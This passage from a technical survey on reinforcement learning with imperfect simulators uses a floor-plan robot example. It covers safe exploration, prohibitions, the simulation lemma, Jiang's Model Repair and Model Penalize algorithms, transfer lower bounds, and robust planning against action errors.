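where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L required. The agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. It also avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and it is only as safe as its mentors.

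Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argue that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor, and study an agent that can decline to act instead. Declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The outcome of acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. In this setting, an algorithm that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can safely find out whether acting is better than declining. The approach also requires a harmless way of doing nothing, which a wheeled robot usually has because it can stop where it is, but a helicopter in flight does not.

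### Exploring in simulation or within limits

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named safe exploration as one of five research problems. Their example is an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They note that random exploration and R-max make no attempt to avoid dangerous actions, and that exploring by following a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than acting at random. A robot that moves at random near the lift may never reach the stairs, but one that plans its exploration will go there on purpose. This is the best safety reason for doing without strategic exploration, though random actions in a dangerous place are still dangerous.

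They describe several remedies. In *simulated exploration*, the agent learns about dangers in a simulator and then behaves more cautiously in the real world. In *bounded exploration*, designers identify a region where even the worst action is recoverable and let the agent explore freely there. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can make mistakes because a person or a backup controller has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can also check in advance whether an action would take it out of the safe region. A human could also approve risky actions, but the agent may need too many approvals, or need them too quickly for a person to judge each action.

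The two remedies complement each other. A floor plan marks the stairs, so a designer can use it to draw the boundary of a safe region without sending the robot to find the edge. But the boundary helps only if the robot can tell which side it is on. A robot that has lost track of its position may cross the boundary while calculating that it is still well inside.

Amodei and colleagues concede that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. The floor plan, for example, doesn't show a wet floor, a parked trolley or a door wedged shut.

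### Absolute prohibitions

The simplest protection is a list of things the agent must never do. Engineers do something similar when they program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues say that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but is unlikely to be feasible for an agent running a power grid.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for prohibitions that no amount of expected benefit can override. He says training in a sandbox leaves three problems. The simulation never matches reality exactly, so some policies that worked in it will fail outside. The agent should also keep learning after deployment, which means trying actions other than the best it knows. Its designers also have less control over the data it learns from at that stage. A ban on extremely harmful acts offers some protection against all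 three problems. He thinks the agent would lose little knowledge by avoiding such acts, because they are very unlikely to be the best ones.

That seems right for the worst acts, but a ban on anything that *might* kill someone would stop a robot from moving. Barrington's solution is to multiply the severity of a violation by its probability and round the result. If it rounds to zero, the agent may weigh the act by its ordinary benefits. This rule has difficulty with exploration, which consists of many small risks. If an episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, the risk from one episode may well round to zero, yet over 14,400 episodes the chance of at least one accident is about 76 per cent. Barrington recognises that a risk can be split into parts that each round to zero, and suggests rounding more finely as the agent's accumulated risk grows. An exploring agent would then eventually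 run out of permitted risk, so the number of episodes would matter.

A prohibition also has to refer to something the agent can recognise. "Do not drive down the stairs" is easy to enforce for a robot that knows its position, but for a robot with only a camera and no decoder, the rule is as hard to follow as the floor plan is to use.

### What real trials and simulators cost

Exploration would be expensive even if it harmed nobody. Abbeel and Ng give the example of an engineer designing a controller for a client. The engineer can more easily tell the client that the next trial is the best attempt so far than ask for a long series of expensive experiments only to collect data.

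At the rates Telrandhe and Sharma measured on a robot arm in 2026, trying each of the 14,400 state-action pairs in the floor-plan example once would take about 218 hours, and a person would have to step in about 1,300 times. Kakade's lower bound also contains the factor (1/ε) ln(1/δ), which is about 92 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, the total would be more than two years of continuous operation. These figures are rough because they apply one short session with an arm to a different machine and a worst-case bound to an ordinary building. Small tasks take much less time. Lupu and colleagues' robot, for example, learned to walk in about an hour.

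Using a simulator shifts the expense from exploring to building the simulator. For the floor-plan navigation task of Li and colleagues, somebody had to scan real homes and offices before a computer could render the training images. Once a simulator exists, further runs cost almost nothing and many robots can share it, so the investment pays off sooner for a fleet than for one robot in one building. An engineer can also learn a simulator from recorded data, but the data often leave out situations that nobody wanted to try on the real machine. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that learned simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong about situations the data do not cover.

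Correcting a simulator also takes real trials. Abbeel and Ng describe a common practice in which engineers build a simulator from data and find a controller that works in it. When the controller fails in reality, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure, so each correction of this kind requires at least one failed run.

An abstract simulator doesn't have to model what the robot's camera sees, and it can be based on a floor plan, which most office buildings already have. The robot then has to get the missing images from real episodes, so how much work this saves depends on how many real episodes it needs.

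### Three reasons to keep an agent out of a state

The safety and cost arguments give different reasons for keeping an agent out of a state, and running fewer trials addresses some of those reasons better than others.

Exploring every state may take too much time or cause too much wear to be practical. Sending a robot to every corner of a large building takes hours and wears out its wheels, but no single trip matters much. Sample complexity is nearly the right measure in this case, because halving the number of episodes roughly halves the total time and wear.

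Some places may be off limits to the agent. A hospital might bar a robot from an operating theatre, and a single entry breaks the rule even if it causes no harm. An algorithm that learns in fifty episodes instead of fifty thousand still breaks the rule if the robot enters the theatre in the first episode. The agent therefore has to know the rule before it starts, and it can get it from a map with the forbidden rooms marked.

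Visiting a state may also destroy the agent. A robot that falls down the stairs cannot use what it has just learned. If its owner has a spare robot and a copy of the data, learning can continue and the loss is only financial. The theory in effect assumes this when it restarts every episode at the lift, but a spare robot and saved data cannot reverse an injury to a person.

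## 2018 to 2021: when an almost correct simulator does not help

The simplest way to use a simulator is *direct transfer*: training a policy in the simulator and then running it unchanged in the target environment. This needs no real trials for learning, but any mismatch between the two can make the policy perform worse. The simulation lemma, an old result, bounds this loss when the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere. But a simulator that is badly wrong in one unknown place can be worthless, even if it is exactly right almost everywhere else.

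For now, the robot again has its position sensor.

### Small errors everywhere

The lemma measures the mismatch by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a simulator predicts that "forward" always works, but the real wheels slip once in a thousand moves, the distance for that action is 0.001. Wagenmaker and colleagues, who trace the lemma to papers by Kearns, Singh and others from around 2000, assume that the distance is at most ε_sim for every state, action and step. Let π_sim be the best policy in the simulator and π* the best policy in the target environment. Then

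V_real(π_sim) ≥ V_real(π*) − 2H²ε_sim.

To see why, imagine running one policy in the simulator and in the building side by side, with the same luck in both wherever possible. On each step the two runs separate with probability at most ε_sim, so they separate at some point in the episode with probability at most Hε_sim. Runs that stay together earn the same reward. Runs that separate can differ by at most H, because each step pays between 0 and 1. The policy's value in the simulator is therefore within H²ε_sim of its value in the building. Applying this to both policies gives

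V_real(π*) ≤ V_sim(π*) + H²ε_sim ≤ V_sim(π_sim) + H²ε_sim ≤ V_real(π_sim) + 2H²ε_sim.

The middle step holds because no policy does better than π_sim in the simulator. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underestimate the value of π* and overestimate that of π_sim.

With H = 10 and ε_sim = 0.001, the loss is at most 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, out of a possible total reward of 10. Longer episodes weaken the guarantee, and with H = 60 the bound is 7.2 out of 60. The robot looking for a room earns at most 1 per episode, so the rewards of separated runs differ by at most 1 and the bound becomes 2Hε_sim, or 0.12. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the simulator could be wrong about no more than one move in 2,400. If the wheels slip on one move in twenty and the simulator ignores this, the bound is 6, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1.

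*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that part of this pessimism comes from the proof. The usual argument adds a new error at every step, even for runs that have already separated. The paper instead tracks the probability that the simulator and the real environment still share, which is at least (1 − ε_sim)^t after t steps. In the ten-step example, this reduces the maximum loss from 0.2 to about 0.09. The paper also constructs a case in which the error for a single policy equals the new bound. In one environment the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and in the other it drops out with probability ε_sim per step into a state with no reward. The tighter bound doesn't help the robot with slipping wheels, because 0.95⁶⁰ is only about 5 per cent, so the two runs will almost certainly separate within sixty moves.

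The same reasoning bounds the accident rate. If a policy never takes the robot down the stairs in the simulator, it does so in the building in at most a fraction Hε_sim of episodes, or 6 per cent with H = 60 and ε_sim = 0.001. This guarantee holds before the robot has made any real trials, which no method that starts from nothing can offer. But 6 per cent is far too high for falls down the stairs, and the guarantee also requires the simulator's error to be small at every state, including the squares next to the stairs.

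### One large error in an unknown place

A floor plan is more likely to be right in most places and completely wrong in a few, such as where builders have since added a door. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) studies simulators with errors of this kind. The agent receives a simulator with the correct states, actions and rewards, but some of the transitions may be wrong. The total reward per episode is at most 1. A state-action pair is ξ-incorrect if the total variation distance between its simulated and real transition distributions is more than ξ. Jiang wanted an algorithm whose number of real episodes is polynomial in the number of incorrect pairs, H and 1/ε, and does not depend on S or A.

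He proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the simulator is wrong about only one state-action pair. In his example, a row of obstacles in a grid world separates the agent from the reward. The row has one gate, and an episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle. The simulator omits the gate, so its only error is the move through it. No policy earns anything in this simulator, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies. The agent has to test the obstacles one by one, like the agent in the corridor of closed doors, and the number of trials grows with the size of the grid. Similarly, a floor plan that omits the only door to the room could be right about 14,399 of the robot's 14,400 state-action pairs, and the robot could still have to look for the door by driving into one stretch of wall after another.

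This does not contradict the simulation lemma. The lemma's bound depends on the largest error at any state-action pair, whereas Jiang counts the incorrect pairs. At the gate, the simulator predicts that the agent will certainly collide, but the agent would get through. The distance between the predicted and real outcomes is 1, the largest possible, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

Jiang's formal proof uses a much smaller error. Suppose the agent chooses among 100 actions, each leading to a different state. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others do so with probability 0.5. The simulator uses 0.5 for all of them. Any policy then falls at most 0.1 short of the best expected reward, so direct transfer does fairly well. To do better, the agent has to find the action with probability 0.6, which takes on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, trials with or without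 the simulator.

### Missing doors and extra doors

To exclude such cases, Jiang first considered requiring the best value in the simulator to be at least as high as in reality. This excludes the simulator with no gate, but not one with a gate in the wrong place. The agent tries the false gate, hits an obstacle and corrects the entry, which leaves it with the gateless simulator again. Anyone could produce a simulator with a misplaced gate by guessing, so it contains no useful information.

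The condition he settled on, "always optimistic", requires the best value in the simulator to remain at least V* no matter which subset of the incorrect pairs has its transitions replaced with the true ones. For example, suppose a floor plan shows the real door to the room and three that do not exist. However many of the false doors the robot has ruled out, the plan still shows the real one, so the condition holds. The robot therefore needs only a limited number of trials to rule out the false doors, but if the real door is missing from the plan, it can need as many trials as it would with no plan.

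A simulator that violates the condition may still be of some use. Jiang's first algorithm guarantees a value within ε of the lowest optimal value among all the partly corrected simulators. If the plan omits the door to the room but correctly shows the way to another goal worth 0.6, the robot is guaranteed nearly 0.6.

Optimism keeps the number of trials low, but it can make those trials more dangerous. When the plan shows a door that does not exist, the robot loses only a little time driving there and finding out. A plan that shows level floor where there is a staircase is optimistic in the same way, but the robot would discover that error by driving over the edge.

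### Correcting the simulator during real trials

Jiang's first algorithm, Model Repair, is for simulators whose transitions the agent can edit.

1. The agent computes the best policy for the current simulator and runs it a number of times in the real environment. If the average reward is close to the simulator's prediction, the agent returns this policy and stops.
2. Otherwise it keeps running the same policy and records where each action leads, until some state-action pair has a set number of records.
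3. It replaces the simulator's transitions for that pair with the recorded frequencies and goes back to step 1.

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a policy that does much worse than predicted must be passing through places where the model is wrong. Jiang shows that it makes at least ε/10 visits per episode on average to incorrect pairs that the agent has not yet repaired, so the repairs eventually end. If k pairs are incorrect, the number of real episodes is at most

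Õ( k · (k + ln(1/δ)) · H⁴ / ε³ ).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, although estimating a full distribution over next states would normally take more samples when there are more states. The agent only needs an accurate estimate of the next state's average future value. That value depends on which incorrect pairs the agent has repaired, and there are at most 2^k combinations. Making the estimates accurate for all of these combinations multiplies the number of samples by roughly ln(2^k), which is proportional to k.

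His second algorithm, Model Penalize, is for simulators that the agent can run but not edit. When the agent finds that a pair is incorrect, it ends every later simulated episode that reaches the pair, with no further reward. The best policy in the simulator then tends to avoid the pair. The bound has H² in place of H⁴, but the guarantee is weaker because the agent avoids places it could have learned about. For example, suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that going through the only door puts the robot directly at its goal. Model Repair corrects the prediction, so the robot can still use the door. Model Penalize ends the simulated episode when the robot tries the door, and the value it guarantees drops to zero.

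With three incorrect pairs, H = 60, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are about 660 million episodes for Model Penalize and more than two trillion for Model Repair. Kakade's lower bound for learning the same floor from scratch is about 1.3 million episodes if its unspecified constant is 1. The first two figures are loose upper limits, so they don't establish whether the algorithms need more or fewer episodes than learning from scratch on a floor of this size. The advantage of these limits is that they don't grow with the size of the building.

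Neither algorithm is safe for a robot that can damage itself. Both need a set number of records of a state-action pair before they change anything about it, and for Model Penalize that number is at least on the order of H²/ε², or 1.4 million. If the plan shows level floor at the top of the stairs, the robot could drive over the edge that many times before the algorithm changed anything. The proof requires these repetitions, although an engineer would stop the robot after the first fall.

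Jiang also proved that the agent must use the simulator to decide which real data to collect. If the agent collects all its data without using the simulator, no algorithm can achieve a bound of this kind, even when the simulator is always optimistic. The proof relies on earlier work showing that finding the best of A actions takes a number of trials proportional to A. If such an algorithm existed, someone could reuse one small dataset with many invented simulators, one for each pair of actions, in which those two actions give higher rewards than the rest. The best action would win every comparison it took part in, so the number of trials needed to find it would grow only with a power of the logarithm of A, contradicting the earlier result.

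The main limitation, which Jiang acknowledges, is the assumption that only a few pairs are incorrect. For Model Penalize, a pair counts as incorrect if the distance exceeds ε/(5H), which is 1 in 6,000 for the robot. If the simulator misjudges how often the wheels slip by more than that, nearly all of the 4,800 forward moves are incorrect and k grows with the size of the floor. Jiang shows that it is enough to count errors that noticeably change the predicted future value. This helps with slips that barely affect the robot's chances, but not with those that take it off its route.

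### Many simulators and no real rewards

Jiang's agent observes its state directly. Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott (2019), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback*, studied an agent that receives observations such as camera images and gets rewards only in simulation. It trains on many full simulators, which are drawn independently from the same distribution as the real environment. The simulators and the real environment all have the same latent states and transitions but differ in their observations and rewards.

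Training produces a policy that takes as input the current image and an estimate of the distribution of images at each place in the building. To use the policy in a real building, the agent only has to collect images there. Transitions are deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves always ends in the same place. The agent repeats each sequence it tried in simulation until it can estimate the distribution of images at the end.

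Besides wheels that never slip, the proof needs five assumptions:

- If two states can produce the same image, each action must have the same future value in both.
- The set of candidate value predictors must contain the right one.
- The probability density of the images must be smooth.
- The predictions must change only gradually when the image distributions change.
- The image distributions of any two states must differ by at least a fixed amount.

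The guarantee also covers only average performance across the buildings the distribution could produce, so the policy may do badly in any particular one.

The main theorem gives the number of real episodes as at most

Õ( ( (H²√A / ε) · ln(S/δ) )^(2 + d/m) ),

where d is the number of dimensions of an observation and m measures how smooth the image distributions are. The number of states appears only inside a logarithm, which suggests that the simulators have almost removed it. But this expression is the number of images the agent needs from a single place. It needs that many at the end of every sequence, and a corollary in the paper's appendix puts the total at up to HSA times as many episodes. The simulators spare the robot the search for routes and the need for real rewards, but it still has to go everywhere. The exponent is also a problem for cameras. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels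 has d = 10,000, so the bound is astronomical unless m is also very large.

### Training on a family of similar environments

An engineer unsure what the building is like could train in many slightly different simulators and look for a policy that works in all of them. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked when this is feasible. They cap the total reward at 1. By the simulation lemma, a policy's value then differs between two environments by at most H times the sum of the largest single-step differences in reward and in transition probabilities. If these differences are much smaller than 1/H, a policy trained in one environment works in all of them. If they are around 1/H, finding a shared policy can take exponentially many queries, each of which tries one action in one state.

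This holds even under several favourable assumptions. The environments have the same states and actions, and one policy is optimal in all of them from the common starting point, a similarity condition that Malik and colleagues call Weak Proximity. Each environment is also easy to solve individually, and the agent may query any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Malik and colleagues prove that finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best can still take on the order of min(A^H, 2^d) queries, where d here is the number of features that describe a state and action.

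The construction is a tree in which each move selects one of two branches. One path to a hidden leaf earns the full reward in every environment. Each environment also has decoy paths that earn the full reward there but nothing in almost all the others. Any one environment is easy to solve because the agent can follow the rewards along a decoy. But to find the shared path, the agent has to search the right subtree halfway down the tree, and with H = 60 there are more than 500 million subtrees at that depth. The full reward is the sum of many small rewards of about 2/H each, so the environments look almost the same at any single step.

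A second construction varies the transitions instead. On the wrong paths, the agent drops out with probability 10/H at each of about H/2 steps. With H = 1,000, the dropout probability is only 1 per cent per step, but only about 0.7 per cent of runs get through all 500 steps.

Malik and colleagues also consider an agent that trains on sample environments and then meets a new one. The agent may need exponentially many training queries before training substantially reduces the number needed to solve the new environment. But it can skip training and solve the new environment directly with a polynomial number of queries. The result therefore limits how much simulation can reduce the number of real trials, but doesn't show that a real robot needs exponentially many. Wagenmaker and colleagues study more structured environments, and point out that the lower bounds of Malik and colleagues do not apply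 there. They prove their own exponential lower bounds for direct transfer combined with random exploration.

Training becomes feasible under a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal in every environment from *every* state, not just from the start. For a robot, the same policy must still be nearly optimal after a wrong turn. Under this condition, rewards can differ between environments by any amount. But the proof requires all the environments to share the same deterministic transitions, which Malik and colleagues concede is very restrictive in practice.

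### Errors of a known kind

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* that when a simulator is slightly wrong everywhere, making up for its errors with real trials can, in the worst case, take about as many trials as learning from nothing. Their agent has data from a source environment whose transition probabilities are within a distance α of the target's at every state and action. To reach an accuracy ε finer than H²α/48, it may need on the order of H³SA/ε² samples from the target environment, the same as without the source data, up to a constant factor. With H = 10 and α = 0.001, the simulation lemma guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 without any real trials, but for an accuracy of 0.002 or better, the simulator may not substantially reduce the number of real trials needed.

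The agent can do better if it knows something about the form of the errors. Qu and colleagues consider environments in which each state-action pair's transition distribution is either identical to the source's or differs from it by at least a known amount β. When β is large, the agent can detect the changed pairs with a rough test and reuse the source data for the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm never needs more samples than the best known method for learning from scratch, and in many cases it needs fewer. It still has to explore the real environment to find the changes.

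*Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) instead starts with several simulators, any of which may be inaccurate, and approximates the real environment as a mixture of them in proportions that depend on the state. If the right mixture is close to reality, the agent has to learn only the proportions, not every transition separately.

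To save real trials in every case, a simulator therefore needs a guarantee that its errors either are small at every state, relative to the horizon and the required accuracy, or take a form that the agent knows in advance and can plan for. A floor plan with an unmarked door meets neither condition. If every wall and door is in the right place but nobody knows exactly how often the wheels slip, the simulator may be wrong about thousands of state-action pairs, with errors too large for the simulation lemma to give a useful bound. But these errors all have the same cause, which the designer can describe before the robot starts moving.

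## 2022: the floor plan as a formal model, and planning for the worst case

In TASID, Liu and colleagues assume that the floor plan's map is right and that the only error is that the robot sometimes makes a different movement from the one it chose. Given an upper limit on how likely these mistakes are, the algorithm can plan for the worst case before the robot makes any real trials, even if nobody knows where or how often the mistakes happen.

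From here on, the robot no longer has its position sensor.

### What the algorithm starts with

The algorithm receives the abstract simulator as a table of the next state and reward for every latent state, action and step. The simulator has the same latent states, actions, starting state and horizon as the target environment, though its transitions and rewards may differ. It must also be deterministic, meaning each action in each state has exactly one result. An ordinary floor plan meets this condition. Liu and colleagues chose a deterministic simulator because it is much easier to build than one that gives the right probability for every possible outcome.

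The algorithm has far less information about the target environment. It doesn't receive the building's perfect decoder φ*, and it can learn about the building only by running episodes that start at the lift.

Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of policy. An *abstract policy* chooses an action from the latent state and the step, for example "at square 17, facing north, drive forward". The algorithm can compute one from the floor plan, but the robot cannot follow it without knowing where it is. The algorithm therefore has to return a *practicable policy*, which chooses an action from the images received so far in the episode.

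### Errors as wrong movements

Let T be the simulator's transition probabilities and T′ those of the target environment. The target environment is an *η-perturbation* of the simulator if

T′_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_a′ T_h(s′ | s, a′) · ξ_h(a′ | s, a), with ξ_h(a | s, a) ≥ 1 − η.

Here ξ_h(a′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment carries out action a′ when the agent has chosen a. The condition on the right means that the environment carries out the chosen action with probability at least 1 − η. The agent receives the reward for the action that the environment carried out.

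Suppose the robot is in a corridor facing north and chooses "forward". It might move one square north with probability 0.92, turn left with probability 0.05 and turn right with probability 0.03. The mistakes have a total probability of 0.08, which is within a perturbation level of η = 0.1. They could be distributed differently on the next square. The algorithm receives η but not ξ.

The idea comes from game theory. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Reinhard Selten wanted to exclude strategies that make no sense in parts of a game that the players never expect to reach. In his solution, as Econlib describes it, each player allows for a small chance that someone's hand will tremble and make the wrong move. This excludes strategies that are good only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Selten let the probability of a tremble shrink towards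 zero, but in the floor-plan problem it can stay as high as η, and the planner assumes that every tremble is the most harmful one possible.

Planning works for any η, but Liu and colleagues require η to be below 0.5 because the robot later has to infer from its images which movement it really made. Suppose the robot ends up on the square that "forward" leads to in the simulator. The probability of this was at least 1 − η if it chose "forward", and at most η if it chose an action that leads elsewhere in the simulator. The difference is at least 1 − 2η, which is positive only when η is below 0.5.

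If an engineer doesn't know η, Liu and colleagues suggest finding it by binary search. The engineer runs the whole algorithm with η = 1/4 and checks whether the resulting policy achieves the guaranteed performance. If it does, the next run uses 1/8, and otherwise it uses 3/8. Each run halves the remaining range, so finding η to within 0.01 takes about six runs, each with its own real episodes.

### Which errors this covers

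Under this definition, the result of a mistake must be one that another action would have produced in the same state. A wheel slip that turns the robot when it should have driven straight on meets this condition. But if the wheels spin and the robot stays where it is, none of its three movements has that result on open floor. The engineer would have to add a fourth action, "wait", to the model, and the number of real episodes grows with the number of actions. A robot that slides two squares instead of one would need yet another action.

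The model excludes a wall missing from the plan, because "forward" fails there every time, while η limits failures to less than half the time. It also excludes a door missing from the plan, as in Jiang's example of the hidden gate, because no action in the simulator leads through it and so no mixture of actions can. One such square puts the whole building outside the model. So does a trolley that blocks a corridor all day, or a wheel that jams and then spoils nearly every later movement.

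The perturbation level η is also a single number for the whole floor. If the wheels slip on 30 per cent of moves on one patch of polished stone and on 1 per cent everywhere else, η must be 0.3, and the plan has to allow for the possibility that any move on the floor could go wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have also modelled errors as wrong actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) studied an agent whose adversary takes over with a fixed probability on each step, and compared this to someone suddenly pushing a robot. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives worn tyres and wrong brake pressure as examples. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and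 colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind TASID, add a medical case in which a doctor recommends a drug and the patient refuses it, forgets it or takes too much.

All these models limit how often an action goes wrong, or how much weight the adversary has. For machines with continuous controls, such as a steering angle, it can be more natural to limit the size of the error. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary may change every action the agent takes, but only by a bounded amount.

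Training against wrong actions may also help with other kinds of error. In experiments with simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues found that it produced policies that coped with changes in the robot's mass, and that it improved performance even when nothing disturbed the robot. These results are encouraging for an engineer whose floor plan has a few other faults, but TASID's guarantee does not cover such faults.

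### The robust policy

Many different buildings are consistent with one floor plan and one value of η. The *robust policy* ρ is the abstract policy with the best guaranteed value over all of them:

ρ = argmax_ψ min_M V^ψ_M

For each abstract policy ψ, the inner part finds the η-perturbation M in which that policy does worst. The outer part picks the policy whose worst result is highest.

There are far too many policies and buildings to compare one by one. Liu and colleagues instead adapt robust dynamic programming, a method for planning when the transition probabilities are not known exactly. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) developed it in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, as did Iyengar (2002) in *Robust dynamic programming*. Iyengar was concerned that planners estimate these probabilities from limited data, and that ignoring the estimation errors can make the resulting policy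 much worse.

The calculation starts after the last step, where no more reward is available and every state is worth 0. It then works backwards. At each step h, it computes two things for every state s:

Q_h(s, a) = R_h(s, a) + V_{h+1}(s′)

V_h(s) = (1 − η) · max_a Q_h(s, a) + η · min_a Q_h(s, a)

Q is the value of an action if it goes as intended this time, and s′ is the state it leads to in the simulator. V is the guaranteed value of the state, assuming that the best action goes ahead with probability 1 − η and that otherwise the environment carries out the worst one. In each state, the robust policy takes the action with the highest Q.

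For example, let η = 0.1, and suppose the robot is one square from the room and facing it. With one move left, "forward" is worth 1 and turning is worth 0, so the guaranteed value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With three moves left, the robot can recover from a wrong turn by turning back and then entering the room. Each of these two moves works with probability at least 0.9, so the state after a wrong turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The guaranteed value rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981.

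The same formula makes the robot avoid places where a mistake is expensive. In a task with larger rewards, suppose the robot can go to either of two places. In the first, the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. In the second, the best is worth 9.5 and the worst 9.2. A planner that ignores mistakes prefers the first place, because 10 is more than 9.5. The guaranteed values are

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 and 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 9.2 = 9.47,

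so the robust policy goes to the second. The preference switches when η is a little over 5 per cent. Below that, the first place is the better choice even in the worst case.

The robot's caution affects its choices before it reaches a dangerous place. Once it is there, the worst possible mistake is the same whichever action it chooses, so it may as well choose the action with the highest Q. For example, suppose a corridor runs straight towards the top of the stairs and the robot has to turn left on the last square. If it chooses "turn left" there but moves forward by mistake, it falls down the stairs. No other action on that square would reduce this risk, so the robot can avoid it only by taking another corridor earlier.

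This planning covers every state on the floor but needs no real episodes. With 60 steps, 4,800 states and three actions, the algorithm computes 864,000 values of Q, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

### Why the worst case can be worked out one step at a time

The recursion picks the worst mistake separately for each state and step. These choices might not be possible together in any one building, in which case the calculated value would be too low.

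Suppose the robot has a misaligned wheel that makes it always slip to the same side, but nobody knows which. On its way to the room, it passes one place where a slip to the left ruins the episode and another where a slip to the right does. With η = 0.1, the recursion assumes the harmful slip at both places and gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But the robot is at risk in only one of them, so the true worst case is 0.9.

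The recursion is exact if the worst case in one place never restricts the worst case in another. Iyengar calls this property *rectangularity* and describes it with an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then chooses the transition probabilities that do the most damage. Under rectangularity, the adversary's current choice never limits its later ones. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the property with three unknown probabilities. The set is rectangular if each probability can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 regardless of the others, but not if fixing one also fixes the other two.

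The set of η-perturbations is rectangular because by definition ξ can take any permitted value independently at each step, state and action. Liu and colleagues could therefore rely on Iyengar's theorem, but they also give a direct two-part proof.

1. They construct one particular building in which the chosen action goes ahead with probability exactly 1 − η, and the action with the lowest Q happens otherwise. This building is within the perturbation level, and no policy earns more than V in it. So no policy can have a guaranteed value above V.
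2. They then take the robust policy in any building within the perturbation level. Its chosen action goes ahead with probability at least 1 − η, and whatever happens instead is no worse than the worst action. So the robust policy earns at least V in every such building.

The two halves together show that V is exactly the best guaranteed value.

The drawback is that the set includes some implausible buildings. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) warn in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that letting the adversary choose independently in each state can lead to very conservative policies, although they note that the problem is intractable for general uncertainty sets. The guarantee still holds for the robot with the misaligned wheel, because its real behaviour is in the set. But the robot may take a long detour to avoid a combination of slips that it could never make.

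### Measuring success against the robust policy

The theory of earlier decades compares the learned policy π with the best possible one. Liu and colleagues compare it with the robust policy, run with a perfect decoder. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm has to return a practicable policy for which

V^π ≥ V^{ρ∘φ*} − ε.

Both values are for the real building, so the robot has to do nearly as well as the robust policy would there, which may be much better than the guaranteed value. The number of real episodes must be polynomial in A, H, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − 2η), and must not depend explicitly on the number of states or images.

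Such a result is possible partly because the assumption about errors means that anything that can happen to the robot by accident is also something it can do on purpose. In Kakade's lower bound, the agent has to find out by trial which action in each state has a small chance of leading to the reward. Here, if a mistake can take the robot to a rewarding place, some action leads there with probability at least 1 − η, and the floor plan shows which one.

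But a search for the *best* policy could still take a number of trials that grows with the size of the building. Suppose the robot may deliver a parcel to any of a hundred rooms, all equally far away on the plan, and has no time for a second attempt at the door. Only the last move can fail, which it does one time in ten at 99 of the doors and never at the remaining one. The best policy succeeds every time and the others in 90 per cent of episodes, so a robot that must come within 0.05 of the best has to find the one good door by trial, as in Jiang's example with 100 actions. A robot that only has to match the robust policy doesn't need to search, because the calculation already gives it a door. It just needs to learn to follow the route there using its camera.

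In this example the robot may lose as much as 0.1 by not looking for the better door. An engineer can calculate an upper bound on this loss from the plan alone. Mistakes only mix actions that the robot could have chosen anyway, so no policy can achieve more than the simulator's best value in any building within the perturbation level. The robust policy achieves at least its guaranteed value, so the loss is at most the difference between the two values. If the simulator's best value is 1 and the guaranteed value is 0.97, searching for a better policy could gain at most 0.03.

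On a dangerous floor, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If the only way to the room takes 60 moves and any mistake ruins the episode, the guaranteed value with η = 0.1 is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. With η = 0.001 it is about 94 per cent. So the guarantee is most useful where mistakes are rare or the robot can recover from them.

Changing the target would not be enough without the floor plan. Guanlin Liu and colleagues studied an agent that aims for the same kind of robust policy but has to learn the transitions from experience. For small ε, their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This grows in proportion to the number of states, S, even though the agent can observe its state directly. Liu and colleagues show that the result can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, because with a perturbation level of zero the problem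 is ordinary reinforcement learning and its lower bound applies.

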